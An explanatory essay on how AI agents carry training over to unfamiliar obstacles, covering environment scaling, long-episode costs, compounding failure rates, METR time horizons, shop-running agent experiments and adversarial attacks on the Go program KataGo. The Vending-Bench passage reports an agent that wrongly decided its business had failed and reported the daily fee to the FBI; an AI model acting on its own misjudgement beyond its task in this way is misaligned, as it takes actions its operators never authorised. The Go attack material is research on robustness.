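| Cheng and colleagues | Subjects | The computer and its tools | Mostly new instances |

Agents generally transferred better when the new environment had more in common with the training environment. An unfamiliar shop's website still has a search bar and a menu, and an agent that has learned to close a pop-up on one site can do it on another. But an agent that moves from BabyAI to WebShop no longer gets a list of allowed actions. Not knowing what it can do is a type of obstacle it didn't face in training, and the larger model's score fell by almost two thirds.

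The last column is only a rough judgement, because none of these teams separated the obstacles that had appeared in training from those that hadn't. If an agent fails to update a server on Toolathlon, the score doesn't show whether the agent met a new obstacle or mishandled a familiar one. The experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about new environments but much less about new types of obstacle.

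### More environments

In several 2026 experiments, transfer grew with the number of training environments, at least in small models. For *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 1,000 simulated services, such as shops and travel sites, at a cost of about 57 cents each. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in 10, 100 or 526 of them and tested it on three outside benchmarks. Training in 10 environments made the model much worse, probably because it adapted too closely to them. Training in 100 improved it substantially, and training in 526 improved it further.

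*Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University and ByteDance, increased the number of training environments from zero to 1,978. As the number grew, the average score on a selection of outside tool-use tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after about 500 environments.

*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, for three models with up to 8 billion parameters, because going from 50 environments to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so one would expect a smaller gain from the second step even without diminishing returns. For terminal work, *SPADE* (2026) cites an experiment with 3,255 generated tasks in which performance improved as the number of tasks grew, and the improvement carried over to a separate benchmark. Microsoft's smaller experiment, with two to twelve detailed worlds, is consistent with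 this result.

The benchmarks in these experiments mostly test the kind of work in the training environments, such as looking up records and calling tools in the right order. The gains were also smaller on harder tasks. On one benchmark, training in 526 environments raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 26.7 points on simple tasks but only 1.1 points on hard ones. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that success on hard tasks depends more on what the model could already do.

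Adding environments doesn't prepare an agent for an obstacle that all of them leave out. The 1,000 services assume that the user has already logged in, so an agent could train in every one without meeting an expired login. More environments can also reinforce a bad habit if all of them reward it. The training penalised refusals to use a tool, and the 8-billion-parameter model's score then fell from 76.4% to 70.8% on the part of a benchmark that tests for made-up tool use.

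Varying the harness around the model might help prevent this. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that developers often add tasks and environments while keeping one harness, and it proposes varying the harness as well. If some harnesses list the available actions and others don't, for example, an agent has less reason to rely on the list.

### Larger models

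The evidence that larger models transfer better is much weaker. A proper test would require training models of several sizes in the same way, and the closest experiments show no clear trend with size. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, from training in the simulated services.

| Outside benchmark | 4B model | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | +9.6 | +12.1 | +8.9 |
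| Customer service | +6.7 | +7.0 | +2.3 |
| Real online services | +0.6 | +4.5 | +3.9 |

The largest model's smaller gains may reflect shorter training, since it had only 32 rounds compared with up to 96 for the others. In Xi and colleagues' experiment, the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters gained almost the same amount in other environments. The larger model in Cheng and colleagues' experiment gained less, but it was also a different kind of model and started from a higher level.

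The best evidence that larger models transfer more of their gains comes from GLM 4.6. Its average gain on the four outside benchmarks was about 5 points, nearly half of its gain in the training environment. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's gain elsewhere was about a twelfth of its gain in training. However, the two experiments used different environments and tests, and customer support for a computer shop is closer to Toolathlon than Minecraft is to a search engine. No experiment described here shows that transfer grows with model size when the training and tests stay the same.

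### From a few environments to thousands

Experiments with one to five environments probably make frontier models look worse at transfer than they are. In the simulated services, the same kind of training did harm with 10 environments but helped with 526. Frontier models train in many more than five, and they usually reason before acting, which protected transfer in most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons. They also start with skills that small models lack, such as using a terminal, so their reinforcement learning can focus on harder things.

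Those experiments better establish how narrow training fails. An agent can come to rely on something its environments always provide, and skills left out of training can decline. Neither problem depends on the number of environments as such. An agent trained in thousands of environments could still depend on a working login and a solvable task if every environment supplied both, just as the BabyAI agent may have depended on its list of actions.

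The positive results are also hard to extend to frontier models. Going from 18% to 38% on a benchmark shows that variety helps a weak model with ordinary tool use, but a frontier model can already handle most ordinary tool use. Its remaining failures are more likely to involve hard tasks and rare obstacles, and the small models gained least on hard tasks. Alibaba's results for Qwen3.5 come from a model closer to the frontier, but they don't separate the effect of variety from that of extra computing power.

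A developer with thousands of environments could test this by removing one type of obstacle, such as expired logins, from all of them. It could then train models of several sizes in 100, 1,000 and 10,000 environments, keeping computing power fixed for each model size, and restore the expired logins for testing. If models trained in more environments recovered better from expired logins, broad training would be helping with a type of obstacle it had never included.

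## Obstacles that appear only in long tasks

An agent encounters an expired login only if it works for longer than the login lasts. If a developer ends every episode after half an hour, a login that lasts a day never expires in training, no matter how many environments the developer uses. Developers still have strong reasons to keep episodes short.

### Why episodes are short

Long episodes are expensive. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize that training uses about $2,400 of computing power on each task, or about $37.50 for each of 64 attempts. If cost rises in proportion to length, an episode a hundred times as long costs about $3,750, and 64 attempts cost $240,000. Cost could rise faster than length, because in most models each new token requires some computation over all the earlier ones.

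Long episodes also take up a lot of memory. At the 320 kilobytes per token that Patel gives for Llama 3 70B, a million-token episode needs 320 gigabytes, enough to fill four 80-gigabyte chips. Running 64 such episodes at once would fill 256 chips. Newer designs need far less memory, but the amount still grows with the length of the episode.

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, so 64 attempts of 1,000 actions each yield at most 64 bits about 64,000 choices. Agents also fail long tasks more often. An agent that gets past each obstacle 95% of the time completes 36% of its attempts at a task with 20 obstacles, but only 0.6% with 100. At 100 obstacles, a group of 64 attempts has a 32% chance of containing at least one success. At 200, that chance is 0.2%, so nearly every group consists entirely of failures and the agent learns nothing from it.

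The last constraint is calendar time. If training is strictly sequential, each weight update must wait for a round of episodes to finish. The table shows how this limits the pace of learning. Its last column assumes 300 updates, about the length of the shorter training runs in Xi, Huang and colleagues' *AgentGym-RL* (2025), which trained small agents.

| Length of an episode | Updates in a year | Time needed for 300 updates |
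|---|---|---|
| One hour | 8,760 | 12.5 days |
| One day | 365 | 10 months |
| One week | 52 | 5.8 years |

Running 10,000 episodes in parallel gives each update more data, but it doesn't shorten a week-long episode. Asynchronous training removes most of the waiting between updates. Copies of the agent start at different times, and the system updates the weights whenever some of them finish, so it could make an update every hour even with week-long episodes. But the experience is then out of date. By the time a week-long episode ends, a system that updates hourly has changed the weights 168 times, and the score reflects the old model's choices more than the current one's. Developers can load new weights into an agent in the middle of an episode, but the result then depends on choices made by many versions of the model. A mistake in the grader also still takes a week to show up.

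An episode containing a week of human work can be shorter than a week, though. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, a 40-hour job takes eight hours, which allows 1,095 sequential training updates a year. But an agent has to wait as long as a person does for a delivery, a court's verdict or the end of the month.

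### What a short episode leaves out

If the agent that installed the data-analysis program also has to keep it running for three months, it will probably face obstacles that didn't exist on the first day.

| Obstacle | Example on the server | Can a short episode include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that surface days later | A wrong time zone spoils the first monthly report | The repair, but not the original mistake |
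| Expiring credentials | The database key stops working after 30 days | Yes |
| Changing software | An automatic update renames a setting | Yes |
| Accumulated clutter | Temporary files fill the disk, and three old scripts do the same job | Yes, though the clutter is not the agent's own |
| Lost context | The agent no longer knows why it kept an old version of a library | Partly |
| Exhausted budgets | The month's computing allowance runs out on the 20th | The shortage, but not the spending that led to it |
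| People who change their minds | The manager now wants weekly reports in another format | Yes, with a simulated manager |

Short episodes could include most of these obstacles, if builders think to add them. A builder can set the clock forward, fill the disk with old files, or start the episode on day 80 of someone else's project.

Such an agent would get practice at fixing mistakes but little at preventing them. To learn to check the time zone on day two, it needs a score that depends on both what it did that day and the report at the end of the month. Zhu and colleagues found a similar imbalance in much shorter tasks, where training made agents better at recovering from mistakes but no better at avoiding them. The imbalance does more harm on a long project because a mistake has longer to spread before anyone notices it.

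### Shops and large software projects

Running a shop is useful for studying delayed consequences, since a bad order on Monday can mean an empty shelf on Friday. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had agents run a simulated vending machine. An agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock by email and sets prices. Each decision is easy, but a full run takes more than 20 million tokens.

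Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. Its worst run ended with $476. In another run, it tried to restock the vending machine before an order had arrived, when it only needed to wait. It then decided that the business had failed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's context filled up, so lost context was probably not the main cause. Agents seem to have made a small mistake, such as getting a delivery date wrong, and then based later decisions on it.

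Later models did much better. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 over a simulated year in a second version of the test, which has dishonest suppliers and late deliveries.

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs also let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The agent lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, the agent announced that it would end discounts, but it was offering them again within days. If the episode had ended with the announcement, it would have been scored as a success.

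In a second phase with newer models, the shop mostly stopped losing money. One change required the agent to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. It approved requests for leniency toward customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

Software projects show the same kind of obstacle on a larger scale. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes having 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into processor instructions. They produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system, using nearly 2,000 sessions over about two weeks at a cost of about $20,000. Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones, and Carlini had to add automatic checks that stopped agents from committing such changes.

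At one point all 16 agents got stuck on the same fault while compiling Linux, and they kept overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the files, chosen at random, so that each agent could work out which of the remaining files caused trouble. Isolating the cause is a step in the troubleshooting routine, and here a person had to set it up.

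These are single projects with older models, and people adjusted the software around the agents during the projects. They are better evidence of what goes wrong in long tasks than of how often it still happens.

### How small failure rates add up

Let a task contain $m$ obstacles. Each has a chance $e$ of being uncovered, meaning that training supplied no ready response, and a troubleshooting routine rescues the agent from a share $r$ of the uncovered ones. If the agent handles every covered obstacle, and one unrescued obstacle ends the task, the chance of success is

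$$S=\big(1-e(1-r)\big)^m$$

With $e=1\%$, $m=100$ and no routine, $S=0.99^{100}$, or 37%. A routine that handles 80% of the uncovered obstacles lowers the risk at each obstacle to 0.2%, so $S=0.998^{100}$, or 82%. The table gives other values for $e=1\%$.

| Obstacles in the task | No routine | Routine rescues 80% | Routine rescues 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% | 95% |
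| 1,000 | 0.004% | 14% | 61% |

The number of obstacles at which success falls to one half is about

$$m_{1/2}\approx\frac{0.69}{e(1-r)}$$

This is 69 without a routine and about 346 with one that rescues 80%. Since only the product $e(1-r)$ matters, a developer gets the same improvement from adding four fifths of the uncovered obstacles to training as from teaching a routine that rescues the agent from four fifths of them. An outsider who sees agents completing longer tasks therefore can't tell from that alone which one happened.

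The formula assumes that obstacles are independent, meaning that failing at one doesn't change the chance of failing at another. This is doubtful because uncovered obstacles may be concentrated in certain tasks. If nine tasks in ten contain none, and each obstacle in the tenth has a 10% chance of being uncovered, the overall rate is still 1%. But agents without a routine would then complete about 90% of the 100-obstacle tasks instead of 37%. Any such variation between tasks raises the average completion rate above what the formula predicts for the same overall rate of uncovered obstacles.

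It also makes retrying less useful. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the length at which it succeeded half the time. The model always solved about a third of them, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts seemed unlikely to get it much beyond two thirds of the tasks. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, six attempts would have produced at least one success on 98% of them.

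Within a single task, dependence can have the opposite effect. An early mistake leaves clutter that causes later ones, and an agent that has lost track of its own decisions may stop recognising obstacles it would have handled on the first day. If the risk of failure at each obstacle doubles from 1% to 2% halfway through a task with 100 of them, the chance of success without a routine falls from 37% to 22%.

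The rescue rate also varies. A missing library raises an error that the agent can troubleshoot, but a wrong time zone causes no visible problem until the report comes out. If late obstacles are more often of the second kind, $r$ falls as tasks get longer, and success falls faster than the table suggests.

### Lengthening episodes gradually

One remedy is to start with short episodes and extend them as the agent improves. In *AgentGym-RL*, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions by searching for information. When limited to 10 interaction rounds, it improved quickly, then collapsed into repeating redundant actions. When limited to five, it improved steadily but reached a ceiling. *AgentGym-RL* attributes the collapse partly to the difficulty of working out which actions had earned the reward.

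Raising the limit in stages avoided both problems. The resulting agent scored 38.25%, against 34.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. That is 17 more correct answers out of 400, so some of the gain could be chance. The staged agent also did somewhat better on the other tests, including website tasks (26% against 22%) and a Minecraft-like crafting game (91% against 89%).

A later version of *AgentGym-RL* tried seven schedules, which scored between 36.8% and 39.1%. The best raised the limit from 5 to 10 to 15 rounds. All seven beat ordinary training, which suggests the exact schedule matters little. But 15 rounds is still a very short task, and nothing in the experiment resembles an expiring key or a change of mind. The experiment supports lengthening tasks gradually as a way to keep training stable. WebGym's better results with a tighter step budget are consistent with this, since an agent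 that hasn't yet learned the basics may only wander in a longer episode.

Companies are moving toward longer tasks, though perhaps not very far. Barber and Denain report growing interest in such tasks, but one founder's example, which runs through several browser tabs and ends with submitting something, might take a person less than a morning.

### Compaction, notes and helpers

Another approach is compaction, in which the model replaces a long history with a summary and continues from there. Reinforcement learning can also train the model to write these summaries. If an attempt succeeds after a summary, training reinforces the summary along with the other actions, which favors summaries that keep the details needed later.

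In November 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained to work across several context windows in this way, and reported that the model had worked on single tasks for more than 24 hours. OpenAI did not publish a comparison that isolated the effect of the training.

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence. Its model reads a long document in pieces and rewrites a fixed-length memory after each. The team trained it by reinforcement learning on texts of about 32,000 tokens, with a context window of 8,000. It could then answer questions about texts of 3.5 million tokens, over a hundred times longer, and lost less than 5% of its performance.

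This shows a skill carrying over to much greater lengths, but the task makes that easier because the work is the same at the thousandth piece as at the first. The document doesn't change while the model reads, and a poor summary of page 10 doesn't alter page 500. A server, however, can change while an agent maintains it, and the agent's early mistakes can damage parts it has to work on later.

The result is relevant to Amodei's remark that models may do worse when companies serve them at longer context lengths than they trained on. The remark concerned the amount of text in the model's context, so Patel seems to stretch it by reading it as a hint about long tasks in general. With compaction, an agent can work for days without having more text in its context than it had in training. Patel's worry would still apply to the other obstacles in long tasks.

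Memory files serve a similar purpose without any training. Carlini's agents began each session with no memory of earlier ones, so they kept notes on their progress and recorded which task each agent had taken. But notes contain only what an agent thought worth writing down. The agent that kept an old library because a backup script needed it has to record that reason, or an agent in a later session may upgrade the library.

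Splitting the work gives each agent a shorter task but does not by itself improve the overall odds, since ten agents with ten obstacles each still face a hundred in total. The benefit comes from checking each part before going on. At a 1% risk of failure per obstacle, each part succeeds about 90% of the time and the whole project about 37%. If a reliable checker allows one fresh attempt at any part that fails, and the two attempts are independent, the project's success rate rises to about 91%. GPT-5's record suggests that repeated attempts often fail together, so the real gain would be smaller.

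Coordination between agents creates further obstacles. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), the company Cursor describes a system in which agents of equal rank claimed tasks through a shared file. The agents held their claims too long, and 20 of them worked at about the speed of two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks. Cursor got better results by having some agents plan and others carry out the plans, and a team organised this way spent about a week building a web browser.

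### What METR's time horizons measure

The best-known measure of ability on long tasks is METR's time horizon. METR records how long human experts take over each of its tasks, then fits a curve to an agent's results. If $t$ is the human time, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and $b$ describes how sharply success falls with length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, the estimate was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55. The interval was so wide because only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

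METR then added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates the best models' time horizon at about a week of human work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is among these models and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

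At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. If the number of obstacles in a task is proportional to its length, the risk $e(1-r)$ must have fallen to a tenth of its earlier value. That would be a large improvement in coverage, troubleshooting or both.

The number of difficult obstacles probably isn't exactly proportional to task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. In the early part of the trend, longer tasks may not have contained many more obstacles that were difficult for a model.

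The horizons are also less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. But people vary widely in how long they take to complete tasks, and a systematic error as large as that variation would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

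For the obstacles on the server, the content of the tasks matters more than the error bars. METR designed its original tasks to be self-contained, clearly specified and checkable by a program. They are long because they take a lot of work, as when each fix in a complex system reveals another fault, not because they involve waiting. An agent that does 40 hours of human work in eight hours won't encounter a key that expires on day 30, and nobody changes its instructions halfway through.

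METR's newer tests cover some of what was missing, and models do worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, but limited that judgement to tasks with checkable results.

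Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons on real work are far shorter than benchmarks suggest. Naam extrapolates from benchmark scores to estimate a leading 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, and compares this with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. The estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. When Naam uses the same models for the benchmark and internal figures, the ratios drop to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

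Even the smaller ratios are striking, but some of the gap may have nothing to do with the agents. Naam discusses the objection that real work includes impossible tasks. If more than a fifth of a company's short requests are impossible, no agent can complete 80% of them, and even an excellent agent will have a measured horizon close to zero. By contrast, people have completed most of METR's tasks. The extrapolation also isn't a METR measurement. Still, METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so a large gap in this direction is believable.

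### Whether ability has outgrown practice

Published training episodes are much shorter than the tasks that the best models complete. *AgentGym-RL* limited episodes to 15 rounds or fewer, and WebGym's best run limited hard tasks to 30 steps, whereas METR's longest tasks take experts days. If frontier companies trained on episodes of similar length, their models are applying what they learned to tasks many times longer.

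But those limits come from small academic models, and the leading American companies don't publish theirs. An agent working at five times human speed finishes a week of human work in about eight hours. Asynchronous training can handle episodes that long, and a large company could afford some at $3,750 an attempt. A model that completes a week-long software task may simply have been trained on similar ones.

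Training may also not need episodes as long as the real task. Much of a long software task consists of shorter ones, each ending in a test that passes or fails, and an agent with good notes can treat each stage almost as a new episode. *MemAgent* shows that a model can learn one stage and repeat it far beyond the training length. If this explanation is right, agents can handle tasks longer than their training episodes mainly when those tasks divide into stages that the agents can check as they go.

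Some obstacles can't be divided this way because a choice on day two looks fine until day 30. Asynchronous training could include these obstacles only if episodes lasted a real month or a simulation moved the clock forward, as in *Vending-Bench*. A simulated clock works well for stock and daily fees, but simulating people is harder because the builder has to decide in advance what the manager will want in week three and how the customers will remember week one.

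## What attacks on Go programs show about gaps in training

A developer who can't predict how an opponent will behave can train a program by having it play against itself. Go programs became far stronger than any person this way, in an environment that developers could reset as often as they liked. Researchers then beat the strongest public program in nearly every game, using a strategy that loses to amateurs.

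### Learning from one's own games

KataGo is a Go program that David Wu created and named after kata, the sequences of movements that martial artists practise without an opponent. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes its training as a loop. A neural network takes in a board position, suggests promising moves and estimates how likely each player is to win. A search procedure tries out those moves and the replies to them, so the network and the search together play better than the network alone. The program plays many games against itself this way, and training adjusts the network to predict this stronger play. The better network then improves the search in the next round.

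These games contain only positions that the program's own choices lead to. If the network rates a move as bad, neither side is likely to play it, so the positions that would follow stay out of the training data. Playing more games mostly adds more of the positions the program already prefers. In the coverage formula, the program largely determines $q_i$, the share of training episodes that contain a given situation.

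There were reasons to think this wouldn't matter much. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy no opponent can exploit. Real self-play should at least expose the weaknesses that are easy to find, because each side gains by exploiting them.

### The ring attack

Go players take turns placing black or white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

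In the attack, the adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo gradually surround it with a closed ring of stones. As *Adversarial policies in Go* explains, the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it by filling the last empty points beside it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. For most of the game, its network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. By then KataGo can't save the ring, and losing that many stones decides the game.

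Wang and colleagues found this attack by training a second network, called an adversarial policy, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how that copy's network would respond in any position. An untrained adversary would almost always lose to the finished program, so the team started it against earlier, weaker versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

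Their first adversary used a simpler trick, getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a move could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the corrected program. A new adversary trained against that program learned the ring attack.

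The adversary that plays the ring attack took 14% as much compute to train as KataGo. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions a program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. More search helped somewhat, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

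The adversary rarely beat other programs without further training, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People had far more success using the attack on other programs. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, learned it from records of the adversary's games and won over 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server, without a computer's help. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Pelrine is an expert but not a professional, and *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares Pelrine's strength to that of an international master in chess.

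### The repairs and the attacks that followed

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions in which a ring attack was under way. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more examples. The retrained networks defended well against the original adversary, but researchers could also retrain the adversary.

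The table shows how often each attack won. The results for 2022 and May 2023 come from Wang and colleagues, the 27% figure from *Adversarial policies in Go*, and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

| Program | Attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before the repairs | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
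| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | The same attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same program | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
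| The same program | The same attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Early in the repair, Wu, posting as lightvector, explained in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that KataGo had improved mostly in positions a few moves before the capture. An attacker who made the capture inevitable much earlier could probably still win. The improvement would take several more generations of networks to reach those earlier positions.

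The December 2023 network had received over twice as much of this training as the May 2023 network, yet the new attack did better against it. The adversary had also trained for longer, so this doesn't show that the network had got worse. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the two latest attacks to the training. Another retrained adversary then beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games by getting it to build a bigger, oblong ring.

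The gift attack exploits a rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one in return, but the rule forbids the recapture. A group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead then survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a marker for each move the rule forbids. But the rule rarely affects who wins, so a network could ignore it and still do well in nearly every training game.

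More search protects KataGo better against the gift attack than against rings. Search is the closest thing KataGo has to adaptation, since it examines the consequences of moves during the game, but it relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network rates a ring as safe when it is going to be captured, the search has to reach the capture itself to correct the error.

Tseng and colleagues also tried to exhaust the possible attacks. For nine rounds, they trained the program against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved program. The program played about 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The final program reliably beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. But the last round's adversary, which had trained against the final program, won 42% of games against it even at 65,536 visits.

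The nine rounds did make the program harder to attack from scratch. A separately trained adversary, using under 5% of the program's training compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board* likewise reports that the new attacks needed more computing power than attacks on an undefended KataGo. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind would eventually make attacks require too much computing power to be practical.

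The remaining repair changed the network's design. All the programs known to be vulnerable probably used convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go program around a vision transformer, which can directly compare distant parts of the board. It reached roughly the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. A retrained ring attack still beat it 78% of the time. The original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer program searched less.

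### Why more examples don't settle it

With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because playing only against itself gives a program little incentive to explore. But in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained 19 by 19 networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. On 24 recorded games of the ring adversary, their conventional network still had an "attack probability" of 70%. Strong human players presumably don't build many rings either, so this result suggests that the rarity of rings matters more than who plays the games.

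Adding transformer layers to the network cut that figure to 24%, but Ju and colleagues tested the modified network on old games and did not train a new adversary against it. KataGo's repaired networks had also done well against the old attack.

Wu thinks the problem is partly missing data and partly that ring-shaped groups follow different rules. Players judge whether an eye will hold by looking at who controls the points at its corners. This rule of thumb usually works, but it fails for rings, because two eyes that look false can keep the whole ring alive. A network that has seen few rings applies the ordinary rule to them and gets the wrong answer.

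Adding examples helps, but Wu describes a "combinatorial explosion" of cases. The groups can have different numbers of empty points beside them, some shared and some not. Their eyes can be large or small, and three or four groups may be fighting at once. Suppose ring positions vary in ten ways, with three options for each, which gives $3^{10}=59{,}049$ combinations. If 0.08% of a million games start from ring positions, those 800 starting positions can cover fewer than 2% of the combinations.

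KataGo doesn't need to see every combination, because what it learns from one carries over to similar ones. But the retrained attacks show that much less carries over than a person would expect. Human players find the variants almost equally difficult, and someone who knows the attack can easily tell a novice how to defend against all of them.

### KataGo's defences in 2026

The known ring attacks have mostly stopped working. In the Go Magic interview from March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying research problem is "still unsolved". In an August interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse said that anyone who tries the ring attack on KataGo now will fail. Morse believes many other weaknesses exist, most of them harder for people to understand.

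Repairs are still piecemeal, with players looking for positions that KataGo misjudges and the developers training on them. KataGo's *Extra Networks* says work on blind spots continued through 2025, and that neural networks remain relatively weak with very large groups and races to capture. In summer 2026, KataGo released transformer networks, which misread complicated fights less often, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to train a new adversary against these networks. Each earlier repair looked successful until researchers trained a new attack, so it's hard to know how robust the 2026 networks are without such a test.

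In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. Instead of using the ring attack, he prepared in a more ordinary way. In the second game, KataGo went into one of the most complicated opening sequences in Go. Morse says that Shin played it perfectly, having memorised the answers from KataGo's own analysis.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

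KataGo practised capturing and protecting groups constantly during training, but the attacks still exposed a gap in how it handled those situations. This is evidence against the claim that frequent practice is enough for competence.

An opponent also changes how much a gap costs. Let $p_i$ be the share of obstacles of type $i$ in ordinary use, as before, and let $f_i$ be the chance that the agent fails at one. Its failure rate in ordinary use and its failure rate against an opponent who knows its weaknesses are then

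$$F_{\text{ordinary}}=\sum_i p_i f_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_{\text{opponent}}=\max_{i\in A} f_i$$

where $A$ is the set of obstacles that the opponent can cause. Suppose an agent always fails at one type, which makes up a millionth of all obstacles, and handles everything else. In ordinary use it fails once in a million obstacles. Against an opponent who can cause that one at will, it fails every time.

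Repairs are also more useful against accidental failures than against an opponent. DeepSeek rebuilds situations in which its models failed and trains on them, much as Wu adds misjudged positions to KataGo's games. If this training generalizes as narrowly as it did in Go, it will first fix the particular failure and close variants of it. That is often good enough for broken installations, because if the variants are equally common, fixing nine tenths of them prevents about nine tenths of the failures. It is less useful against an opponent, who will look for the variants that remain.

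Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should have been an unusually easy setting in which to make an AI robust. KataGo plays far better than people, its opponent can only place a stone or pass, and the game is already adversarial. A person trying to stop an agent has many more options than a Go opponent does.

But the attackers in Go had advantages that real opponents often lack. They could query a fixed copy of the program and train against it for the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one data-centre chip. A shop that sees an agent for the first time can't do this. However, attackers needed that access more to find the weakness than to use it. Pelrine needed only game records to use it, so one well-equipped group could find a trick that many others then use.

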